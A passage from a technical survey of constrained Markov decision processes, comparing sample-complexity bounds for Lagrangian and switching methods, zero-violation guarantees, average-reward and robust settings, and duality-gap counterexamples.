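Ding and colleagues prove a corollary of this kind for NPG-PD with softmax tables and exact values. They tighten the constraint by an amount proportional to ε, which must be less than ξ/2, and double the multiplier's cap to 4H/ξ because the tighter problem has a smaller margin. After O(1/ε²) updates, the average optimality gap is O(ε) and the average violation is zero. As before, the guarantee covers the average over all iterates, so individual policies may exceed the limit.

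The bound "of order ε" on the lost reward also contains the factor H/ξ. The proof sets δ = ε and bounds the loss by 2εH/ξ, which is 20ε when H = 100 and ξ = 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, a user must then set ε to 0.5 or less. The number of updates grows as 1/ε², so ε = 0.5 takes about 400 times as many updates as ε = 10.

The same proof also shows why a Lagrangian method can need fewer samples than the rule predicts. The convergence proof bounds the gap plus C times the violation by a total error R, where C = 2H/ξ is the cap. The violation is then at most Rξ/H. Once R falls to ε/2, the violation is at most εξ/(2H), which is exactly δ. Weighting the violation by C therefore lets the algorithm bring it down to δ without reducing its other errors to δ.

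The earlier Lagrangian count for simulated runs already contained the factor (1 + C)², so a small margin raised the count even when violations were allowed. Tightening only halves the error allowed in the proof, which requires about four times as many runs. The table gives approximate counts for H = 100, S = 20, A = 5, ε = 10 and ξ = 10.

| Method | Violation up to 10 | No violation |
|---|---|---|
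| Switching, exact values | 800,000 updates | 320 million updates |
| Lagrangian, exact values | 400,000 updates | 64 million updates |
| Switching, simulated runs | 130 billion runs | 20 million billion runs |
| Lagrangian, simulated runs | 36 billion runs | 160 billion runs |

With simulated runs the difference is very large, mostly because the switching method needs an accurate constraint test at every update. The table's figures are upper bounds from simplified proofs, and a switching method that reused old runs would do better than these bounds.

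Bai and co-workers built tightening into primal-dual methods before these results. Their 2022 conservative stochastic primal-dual algorithm reaches zero violation with SAH⁶/(ε²ξ²) samples on the ordinary scale of values. Vaswani and colleagues explain the H⁶ with the argument above. An unconstrained method of this type needs SAH⁴/ε² samples, and replacing ε by εξ/H multiplies that number by H²/ξ². They also note that the bound depends on other, possibly large, problem-dependent quantities and keeps the factor 1/ξ² even when small violations are allowed.

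In 2023 Bai and co-workers published a conservative version of NPG-PD. Ding and colleagues list it as needing 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ trajectories, the same as their own method, with an additional error due to the policy class.

### The algorithm that reaches the limit

When violations of up to ε are allowed, the method of Vaswani and colleagues needs SAH³/ε² simulator queries, which is the best possible even for problems without a constraint. They also prove that SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) queries suffice, up to logarithms, when no violation is allowed. For H = 100, S = 20, A = 5, ε = 10 and ξ = 10, ruling out violations raises this bound from one million to 100 million.

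One algorithm achieves both bounds, with different settings:

1. Draw N random next states for every state-action pair and use the observed frequencies as an estimate of the transition probabilities.
2. Add a small random number to every reward.
3. Loosen the limit if violations of ε are allowed, or tighten it if they are not.
4. Start with λ = 0. Find the best policy in the estimated model for the reward minus λ times the cost, using any standard planning method.
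5. Raise or lower λ according to that policy's cost value in the estimated model, keep it between 0 and the cap, and round it to the nearest point on a fine grid.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 T times and return the mixture of all T policies.

The algorithm collects all its data in step 1. It solves a complete unconstrained problem for each value of λ, whereas NPG-PD improves its policy a little at each update.

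The random rewards in step 2 and the rounding in step 5 are there for the proof. For a policy chosen in advance, the estimated value is close to the true one if N is large enough. But the policies in step 4 depend on the data, so a policy may look good only because the data overestimate its value. Rounding λ to a grid solves much of this problem, because the algorithm can then produce policies only from a finite list. The proof covers the whole list at once, and N depends on the list's length only through its logarithm. The random rewards ensure, with high probability, that the best action in every state is better than the second best by at least a minimum amount. A small change to the model then leaves the policy unchanged, so the proof can treat the policy as nearly independent of the data for any single state-action pair.

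Errors in the values of these policies are of order √(H³/N), up to logarithmic factors. If an error of ε is acceptable, N must be about H³/ε². Under a strict limit, the error must be of order εξ/H, so N must be about H⁵/(ε²ξ²). The tightening rule with k = 2 gives the same increase, by a factor of 4H²/ξ².

The constants make zero violation require many more samples than the formulas suggest. The proof divides the permitted loss of reward among five sources of error, so it tightens the constraint by only εξ/(40H), half the figure stated in the theorem. The resulting requirement on N has a constant about 2,500 times the one for relaxed feasibility. In the example, moving to zero violation therefore multiplies the proven requirement by about 250,000 instead of 100. The number of iterations also rises from 26 million to about 10 trillion, and each iteration requires solving a planning problem.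 The result establishes how much data is needed, but a practical implementation would need a faster way to solve the estimated problem.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the price

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate their lower bound with a choice between two options. The risky option has a reward value of H and a cost value of d + ξ, and the safe one has a reward value of 0 and a cost value of d − ξ. The best feasible policy chooses each with probability ½ and has a reward value of H/2.

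Suppose H = 100, ξ = 10, and the learner overestimates the cost of the safe option by 1. To satisfy the limit under its estimates, it must choose the safe option with probability 10/19, or about 0.526, which lowers the reward value from 50 to 47.4. In general, overestimating the cost by e lowers the reward value by about eH/(4ξ). If the learner underestimates the cost by 1 instead, it chooses the safe option too rarely and exceeds the limit by about 0.5.

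When a violation of ε is allowed, the learner can leave such errors uncorrected. Under a strict limit it has to guard against both, so it must estimate the cost value to an accuracy of order εξ/H.

The full proof builds this difficulty into a large problem. A branching path leads from the start to any of about S states. From each one, the learner can take a safe exit or continue to another state with A actions. These actions differ only in how long the learner is likely to stay in that state, where it collects both reward and utility (higher utility is better). In one version, a known reference action is the best. In each of the other versions, one of the S × A remaining actions is slightly better than the reference.

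The difference changes the reward value of an action by only about εξ/H, so in a problem without a constraint a learner with a tolerance of ε could ignore it. The constraint magnifies the effect because the better action also brings the learner closer to the required utility. The learner can then use the safe exit less often, which raises the best reward value by about ε. A learner that misses the better action is therefore not within ε of the optimum.

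To detect such a small difference, the learner needs about H³/(εξ/H)² = H⁵/(ε²ξ²) samples of an action. It cannot know beforehand which action to check, so it has to check all of them, which gives a total of

SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²).

This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. It holds for γ close enough to 1 and for small enough ε and failure probability, and it applies to every algorithm that uses the simulator, with or without a multiplier. It grows without limit as ξ approaches 0.

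### When nobody knows the margin

The algorithm for strict feasibility uses ξ to set both the tightening and the cap on the multiplier. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner can estimate ξ with few samples by looking for the policy with the lowest cost. It starts with the guess g = H and halves g each round. In each round, it draws about H³/g² next states per state-action pair, estimates the lowest achievable cost value, and stops if that estimate is at least 9g below the limit.

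The last round uses most of the queries, and the total is about SAH³/ξ² up to logarithmic factors. The estimate is within 20% of the true margin with high probability. The main algorithm uses (H/ε)² times as many queries, so the search adds about 1% when H = 100 and ε = 10. If the true margin is 0, the search will almost certainly continue indefinitely, so a user needs to set a minimum margin below which it stops.

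Any lower bound on the margin is also safe to use, but requires more samples. If the user enters 5 when the true margin is 10, the formula gives four times as many queries as necessary.

A switching method with a simulator can use the same search. Without a simulator, the learner can run an unconstrained method on the cost alone, as Jain and colleagues do to compute a cap for their multiplier.

### Several constraints

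*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends the algorithm to m constraints, with one multiplier for each. The margin ξ is now the room that a single policy can leave below all limits at once. The bounds are

m·SAH³/ε² for violations of up to ε, and m³·SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) for zero violation.

For m = 1 they reduce to the earlier ones. If the margin stays the same, zero violation takes 27 times as many samples with three constraints as with one.

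Part of this growth comes from the grid. The number of combinations of grid points grows exponentially in the number of multipliers m, so its logarithm grows in proportion to m. The paper attributes the remaining factor of m² to a later step of the proof, which squares this term, and suggests that a better proof could remove it. The bound of Bai and co-workers grows only in proportion to m, but it contains H⁶ instead of H⁵. So with H = 100, the newer bound is smaller when there are fewer than ten constraints.

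For relaxed feasibility, an earlier algorithm's bound has only a log m factor, but it grows with S² instead of S. The same stored transitions can be used for every constraint, so a bound with both S and log m seems plausible, and the paper lists it as a goal.

### Long-run averages

With a discount factor, the horizon H measures how far ahead a decision matters. A building manager may instead care about average comfort and average electricity use per step over many years. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies this average-reward setting, where all values lie between 0 and 1 and two other quantities replace H.

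The *bias span* h is the difference between the largest and smallest bias across states. The bias of a state is the total reward or cost that a policy gains or loses, relative to its long-run average, because it starts there. For example, a heating policy that starts in a cold house loses some comfort before the house warms up. The *transient time* B is the longest expected time a policy takes to reach the states it will keep returning to.

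With a simulator, they prove bounds of

SA(B + h)/ε² for violations of up to ε, and SA(B + h)/(ε²ξ²) for zero violation,

up to logarithms. With S = 20, A = 5, B + h = 50 and ε = ξ = 0.1, the formulas give 500,000 and 50 million queries. The strict bound has an additional 1/ξ² but no H² because values can now differ by at most 1. Tightening by δ therefore loses at most δ/ξ, and the tightening rule gives a factor of (2/ξ)².

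Their algorithm replaces the long-run problem with a discounted one with a very long horizon and solves that as before. For relaxed feasibility the horizon is 16(B + h)/ε, or 8,000 steps in the example. For zero violation it is 128(B + h)/(εξ), or 640,000 steps. At such horizons, applying the discounted bounds directly would require far too many samples. Wei and colleagues avoid this with an assumption about how much discounted values vary from one step to the next. The user must also supply bounds on B and h that hold for every deterministic policy, and these may be hard to find in an unfamiliar environment.

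The lower bound has two parts. Any algorithm, including one that chooses which state-action pairs to sample as it goes, needs SAh/(ε²ξ²) queries on some problem. The second part, SAB/(ε²ξ²), is proved only for algorithms that sample every pair equally often, so an algorithm that samples more selectively might need fewer queries when the transient time is long.

### Learning without a simulator

Liu and colleagues obtain the same two formulas for a learner that can only run episodes of H steps from the start. Zero violation takes

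SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) episodes.

In the example, that is 100 million episodes, or ten billion steps.

Their algorithm adds a bonus to the reward where it has little data, to encourage exploration, and subtracts a similar bonus from the cost. It therefore underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions, and compensates by lowering the cost limit when violations are not allowed. Under relaxed feasibility, it raises the limit instead, which removes ξ from the bound, as it did with a simulator. In each episode, the learner follows a mixture of policies computed with a multiplier on a grid. It updates its model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step of the episode has doubled, because more frequent updates would make the estimated values and transitions depend on each other in more ways than the proof can handle.

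Liu and colleagues conclude that learning from episodes is as easy as learning with a simulator. The sample-complexity formulas match, but, as with relaxed feasibility, an episode contains H transitions and a simulator query only one. They also build on earlier work that assumes the learner already knows one safe policy and its exact cost. A learner with a simulator does not need this knowledge.

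The table collects the bounds, without constants and logarithms. In the average-reward row, ε and ξ are amounts per step.

| Setting | Unit | Violation up to ε | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, one constraint | Queries | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) |
| Discounted, m constraints | Queries | m·SAH³/ε² | m³·SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) |
| Average reward, one constraint | Queries | SA(B + h)/ε² | SA(B + h)/(ε²ξ²) |
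| Episodes of H steps, one constraint | Episodes | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) |

### Do the limits favour a multiplier?

All four upper bounds come from Lagrangian algorithms, while the lower bounds apply to both families. This doesn't mean that a multiplier is necessary for the best sample count, because much of these algorithms' efficiency comes from reusing stored data. NPG-PD also has a multiplier, but with fresh runs at every update its published total is 1/ε⁴.

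A switching method can use stored data as well. Suppose it estimates the transition probabilities once and then runs CRPO inside the estimated model, where it can compute every value exactly. All its tests and policy steps are then free of sampling noise and need no further queries. Vaswani and colleagues note that any method of solving the estimated problem, used as a black box, achieves relaxed feasibility with

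S²AH³/ε²

queries. CRPO is such a method. It would reach the 1/ε² rate without a Slater margin, and with far fewer iterations than their own algorithm needs. By the tightening rule, the strict version would need about S²AH⁵/(ε²ξ²) queries.

The drawback is the extra factor S, the number of states, which raises the relaxed count in the example from 1 million to 20 million queries. The factor appears because a black-box argument requires accurate estimates for every possible policy. The grid removes this requirement for the Lagrangian algorithm, since each of its policies solves one of a short list of unconstrained problems. A CRPO policy depends on every earlier update, so no short list contains all the policies CRPO might return. Vaswani and colleagues leave extending their bounds to black-box solvers for future work, and such a proof would also cover switching.

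## Robust problems, where strong duality fails

Every guarantee so far assumes that the policy will run in the environment that supplied the data. A heating controller that learns in a simulator may face a house with draughtier windows and exceed its electricity limit. A *robust* CMDP allows for such differences. The designer takes a *nominal* transition model P₀, such as the simulator, and chooses a set 𝒫 of models around it. Each policy then gets its worst values over the set:

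V_r^rob(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of V_r^P(π), and V_c^rob(π) = max over P in 𝒫 of V_c^P(π),

where V^P is the ordinary value under model P. The problem is to maximise V_r^rob(π) subject to V_c^rob(π) ≤ d, so a feasible policy meets the limit in every model in 𝒫. Most papers use *rectangular* sets, in which the next-state probabilities of each state-action pair vary independently of the others. Dynamic programming can then find the worst case for a given policy.

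### A counterexample to strong duality

The usual proof of strong duality for ordinary CMDPs relies on averaging occupancy measures. In a robust problem, a policy's occupancy measure depends on which model is worst for it, and the average of two measures from different models may not belong to any policy. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives an example in which the set of worst-case occupancy measures is not convex. The usual proof therefore breaks, though strong duality could still hold. Ma and colleagues gave a counterexample showing that it can fail.

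The example has two states and two actions, and can be pictured as a robot that is either working or charging. After one step on the charger, the robot always returns to work. At work, it either stays or tries to reach the charger, and an attempt succeeds with a probability anywhere between ¼ and ¾. Each step at work earns a reward of 1, and each step on the charger earns a utility of 1. The discount factor is 0.5, so H = 2. The utility value must be at least 1/9.

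The worst case for the reward is a success probability of ¾, which often takes the robot away from work. The worst case for charging is ¼. The robust problem uses both worst cases, even though no single model contains both.

Let r and u be the worst-case reward and utility values. If the success probability were known, r would equal 2 − u for every policy, because each step is either work or charging. This is a straight line, as in the heating problem. In the robust problem the relation is

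r = 3/(1 + u) − 1,

a curve that bends below its chords. The best policy that meets the requirement tries to charge with probability 8/17 and has a reward value of 1.700. The chord between "never charge" (u = 0, r = 2) and "always try" (u = 2/9, r ≈ 1.455) passes through 1.727 at u = 1/9. That is the optimal value of the dual problem, so the duality gap is 0.027.

Ma and colleagues illustrate their formulas with a requirement of 1, which no policy can meet because u is at most 2/9. The formulas are correct, and a requirement of 1/9 gives a valid counterexample.

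No multiplier gives the correct policy the highest score here. The score r + λu is convex in u, so one of the two extreme policies, never charging or always trying to charge, always scores highest. At the best multiplier, about 2.45, the extremes tie and the correct policy scores 0.027 less than either. A Lagrangian method that finds the best policy for each multiplier therefore produces only the extremes.

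### What a multiplier can still guarantee

The dual function remains an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy. In the example, the dual value is 1.727, so a policy with a reward of 1.700 is within 0.027 of the best.

Wang and colleagues also show that the Slater condition still bounds the best multiplier. Their primal-dual algorithm takes gradient steps on the policy and the multiplier, and adds a small term that pulls the multiplier towards zero and fades over time. They prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small step helps, and that the policy there meets the limit in every model. They do not prove that this policy is close to optimal.

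Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, give a two-model example of a stationary point that is far from optimal. The objective is worst in one model and the constraint in the other, and their gradients cancel near one policy. A gradient method gets trapped there, although that policy's score is at least 3γH/16 worse than the best, or about 19 on a scale of 0 to 100 when γ = 0.99. This can happen even with the optimal multiplier.

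### The epigraph form

The same paper proposes an alternative without a multiplier. For a reward target y, define the shortfall of a policy as

Δ_y(π) = max{ y − V_r^rob(π), V_c^rob(π) − d }.

A policy whose shortfall Δ_y(π) is at most 0 reaches the target y and meets the limit, so the best achievable reward is the highest y for which such a policy exists. An outer loop finds this y by bisection. For each y it tries, an inner loop reduces the shortfall by following the gradient of whichever term is larger.

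In the robot example, the smallest shortfall for a target of 1.8 is 0.029, so the target is too high. For a target of 1.6 it is −0.030, so the target can rise. The search converges to 1.700, the true optimum, with no duality gap.

Kitamura and colleagues argued in 2024 that the inner loop could not get trapped because it follows one gradient at a time and never adds conflicting ones. They concluded that about 1/ε⁴ worst-case evaluations were enough. An erratum has since withdrawn this result. The epigraph form is still valid, but the proof about the inner loop wrongly treated a minimum over several gradients as a minimum over their averages. For example, gradients of −1 and +1 each give a direction of improvement, but their average, 0, gives none. When the two terms of the shortfall tie, the inner loop can alternate between opposing gradients, which has much the same effect as adding them.

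*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient descent can get stuck near a suboptimal policy even without a constraint. In its example, which has three states, two actions and two models, a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 is a strict local minimum, although another policy costs 0.1. Gradient descent with a small enough step stays within three step sizes of that minimum. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also proves that such local minima exist.

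The 2026 paper also proves that finding a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient algorithm. When 𝒫 is a finite list of models, the result covers any accuracy finer than γ³H/2, or about 49 on a scale of 0 to 100 when γ = 0.99. For rectangular sets and a list of costs, it covers only accuracies finer than γ²/(2(2−γ)), or about 0.49, so it does not rule out an efficient method for ε = 10.

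Deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is also NP-hard, even for rectangular sets. This hardness result requires several limits, because with one limit it is enough to find the lowest worst-case cost by dynamic programming.

These results apply to any algorithm, with or without a multiplier, so an efficient method can have a general guarantee only under assumptions that exclude the hard cases.

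### Following the dominant signal, step by step

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, remove the search over targets. Let G(π) = H − V_r^rob(π) be the reward that a policy forgoes. With a fixed weight W and a cushion s ≥ 0, they minimise

F(π) = max{ G(π)/W, V_c^rob(π) − d + s }.

With several limits, each adds a term of the second kind. Starting from the uniform policy, each update works as follows:

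1. Estimate the worst-case value of the reward and of each cost. If 𝒫 contains all models within a given KL divergence of the nominal one, the worst model has a known form: it shifts probability towards expensive next states by an exponential factor. Samples from the nominal model are therefore enough.
2. Find the largest term of F.
3. Take one multiplicative-weights step to reduce that term, with action values from its own worst model.

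After T updates, the algorithm returns the policy with the lowest F, so the user gets a single policy and not a mixture.

Without a cushion, this algorithm is CRPO's switching rule with a tolerance that depends on the policy. It takes a cost step when the excess cost is above G(π)/W, which is at most H/W. In the robot example with W = 20, the policy that minimises F has a reward value of 1.733 and misses the charging requirement by 0.013. A larger W reduces the violation.

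CRPO's proof does not carry over to robust problems. It averages the distance to π⋆ over the states that π⋆ visits. In a robust problem, those visits depend on the worst model, which changes from update to update, so the distances no longer cancel in pairs. Ganguly and colleagues replace each worst model with the nominal one in their proof, which works only if no iterate does better than the comparison policy from any state. They ensure this by assuming that a single policy minimises F from every starting state.

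Under plain switching, a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than π⋆, so the replacement fails. Ma and colleagues made this mistake in an early version of their robust variant of CRPO, and correcting it added the error floor to their bound. They expect ordinary CRPO, trained on the nominal model, to have the same kind of floor, so the theorem does not show that the robust variant is better. The robust variant did better in their gridworld test, where it learned a longer, safe route while CRPO took a shortcut that breaks the limit when the ground is slippery.

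Ganguly and colleagues also assume that for some β below 1, no model in 𝒫 makes a transition more than β/γ times as likely as the nominal model does. They call this assumption common, but it is very restrictive when the horizon is long. With γ = 0.99, a transition's probability can rise from a nominal 0.50 to at most 0.505. In the robot example γ is only 0.5, so probabilities can almost double, which allows a range of ¼ to ¾ around a nominal ½. Their experiments did not enforce the assumption, and the algorithm still found feasible policies. It was also several times faster than the epigraph method, taking 49 seconds on a river-crossing task compared with 191 to 290 seconds.

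### How slack helps

F contains the reward divided by W, so getting the reward to within ε requires minimising F to within ε/W. The error in F shrinks as 1/√T after T updates, so this takes on the order of W²/ε² updates. Ganguly and colleagues set W = 2H/ε to keep the violation below ε without a cushion, so the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁴.

Now suppose that the best feasible policy leaves a known room of ξ⋆ ≤ 1 below the limit. Set s = ξ⋆ and W = 2H/ξ⋆. For π⋆ the cost term of F is at most 0, so F(π⋆) = G(π⋆)/W. The returned policy π̂ has F(π̂) ≤ (G(π⋆) + ε)/W, from which two bounds follow:

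G(π̂) ≤ G(π⋆) + ε, and V_c^rob(π̂) − d ≤ (H + ε)/W − ξ⋆ ≤ 0 for ε ≤ H.

The policy is within ε of the optimum and never exceeds the limit. W no longer depends on ε, and the number of updates grows only as 1/(ξ⋆²ε²).

This assumption is much stronger than the Slater condition, because it requires the best feasible policy, not just some policy, to satisfy the limit with a margin. Small changes to that policy then remain feasible, so it is a local optimum of the worst-case reward even without the limit. Kitamura and colleagues show that this reward has no inferior local optima when the uncertainty set is rectangular and the starting distribution covers every state. Under those conditions, the best feasible policy is also the best policy without the limit, so the faster rate applies only to problems in which the limit does not lower the best achievable reward.

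The method can still handle a binding limit, because the same inequalities hold for any comparison policy that stays at least s below the limit d. The returned policy is then feasible and within ε of the best policy under the limit d − s. In the robot example, s = 0.02 gives a feasible policy with a reward value of 1.656, which is 0.044 below the optimum. For this loss to shrink in proportion to ε, s must shrink too, so W grows as 1/ε and the number of updates is again of order 1/ε⁴.

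### Long-run average costs

Satheesh and colleagues apply the same merged objective to long-run average costs. The weight is W = 4/max{ε, ξ⋆}, without a factor of H, because averages lie between 0 and 1.

Evaluating a policy is harder in this setting because, without discounting, robust dynamic programming does not shrink the error by a factor of γ on each pass, as it does with discounting, under the usual measures of distance. Their critic instead uses a measure that ignores differences that are constant across states, and the error does shrink under that measure.

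The number of samples needed for an unbiased estimate of the worst case depends on the uncertainty set. In a *contamination set*, the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − R and is otherwise arbitrary. One sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate, (1 − R) times its cost value plus R times the highest cost value of any state. For sets based on total variation or Wasserstein distance, the worst-case value is not linear in the nominal probabilities, so an estimate from a few samples is biased. The critic corrects the bias by drawing a random number of samples, usually few but occasionally many. In both cases, the reported count is about 1/ε² samples per evaluation.

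The density condition of Ganguly and colleagues would allow no uncertainty when γ = 1. Satheesh and colleagues instead assume that a policy's worst-case gap to the best policy is at most a constant times the improvement available from switching actions, as measured by the policy's current action values and averaged over the states it visits in the nominal model. A policy that can't be improved this way is then optimal, so the condition excludes by assumption the suboptimal policies that the 2026 paper found can trap a method.

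### Where the samples go

| Method | Updates | Total samples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epigraph form, Kitamura and colleagues | 1/ε⁴ | None stated | Withdrawn by the erratum |
| Dominant signal, Ganguly and colleagues | 1/ε⁴, or 1/(ξ⋆²ε²) with slack | 1/ε⁶, or 1/ε⁴ with slack | Bounded transition ratios; one policy minimises F from every state |
| Average cost, Satheesh and colleagues | 1/ε⁴, or 1/(ξ⋆²ε²) with slack | 1/ε⁶, or 1/ε⁴ with slack | Every policy can reach every state in every model; worst-case gap tied to the nominal model |
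| Robust CRPO, Ma and colleagues | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | Error floor proportional to the size of 𝒫; every policy visits every state |

By these counts, reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as many samples without slack and 10,000 times as many with it, compared with 100 times as many for the best Lagrangian methods on ordinary CMDPs. Satheesh and colleagues also list robust methods without constraints that need about 1/ε² samples, so the higher counts come from combining robustness with constraints. One factor of 1/ε² comes from running a new worst-case evaluation at each update, much as in CRPO. The rest comes from the number of updates, which the weight W increases when there is no slack.

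The sample totals for the case without slack may be too low. In the proof by Ganguly and colleagues, errors in the worst-case cost enter F without being divided by W, and F must be accurate to ε/W. Since W = 2H/ε, the required accuracy is of order ε²/H, which takes about 1/ε⁴ samples per evaluation and 1/ε⁸ in total. Ganguly and colleagues count 1/ε² per evaluation. With slack, the correction changes only the dependence on H and ξ⋆. The average-cost result may have the same problem, because it combines the same target for F with a critic of accuracy ε.

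### The Lagrangian reply

The duality gap depends on which policies are allowed. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) allows mixture policies and defines a mixture's worst-case value as the average of its members' worst-case values, as if the worst-case model were chosen after a policy is drawn from the mixture. The reward and constraint values are then linear in the mixing probabilities, and strong duality holds under the Slater condition.

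In the robot example, choosing between never charging and always trying to charge by a fair coin toss gives a utility value of 1/9 and a reward value of 1.727. This reward value is higher than that of the best single policy, and the difference equals the duality gap. But the robot never charges in half of the episodes, which is the usual objection to mixtures.

Even when strong duality holds, the problem is not easy to solve. For each multiplier λ, the algorithm needs a policy that maximises V_r^rob(π) − λV_c^rob(π). The reward and the weighted cost do not merge into a single reward, as they do in an ordinary CMDP, because the two worst-case values may come from different models. Zhang and colleagues prove that no update rule that shrinks errors by a factor γ and is linear in the policy, as the usual rules are, converges to this difference for every policy. This rules out the standard methods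 that pick the best action in each state.

They do give a complete method for contamination sets with a *fail state*, which the system cannot leave and which gives zero reward and utility. (If the constraint limits cost instead, the fail state would need a cost of 1 per step.) Whenever nature can choose the next state, the fail state is the worst choice for every policy, for both reward and utility. The robust problem is therefore an ordinary CMDP with discount factor γ(1 − R), and the Lagrangian methods that need 1/ε² samples apply.

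In a car-racing simulator with limits on slow driving and on driving near the edge of the track, training with discount factors of 0.925 and 0.90 instead of 0.95 shortened the effective horizon from 20 steps to about 13 and 10. When the car's power, inertia, brakes or steering changed, the policies trained with shorter horizons met the constraints more often.
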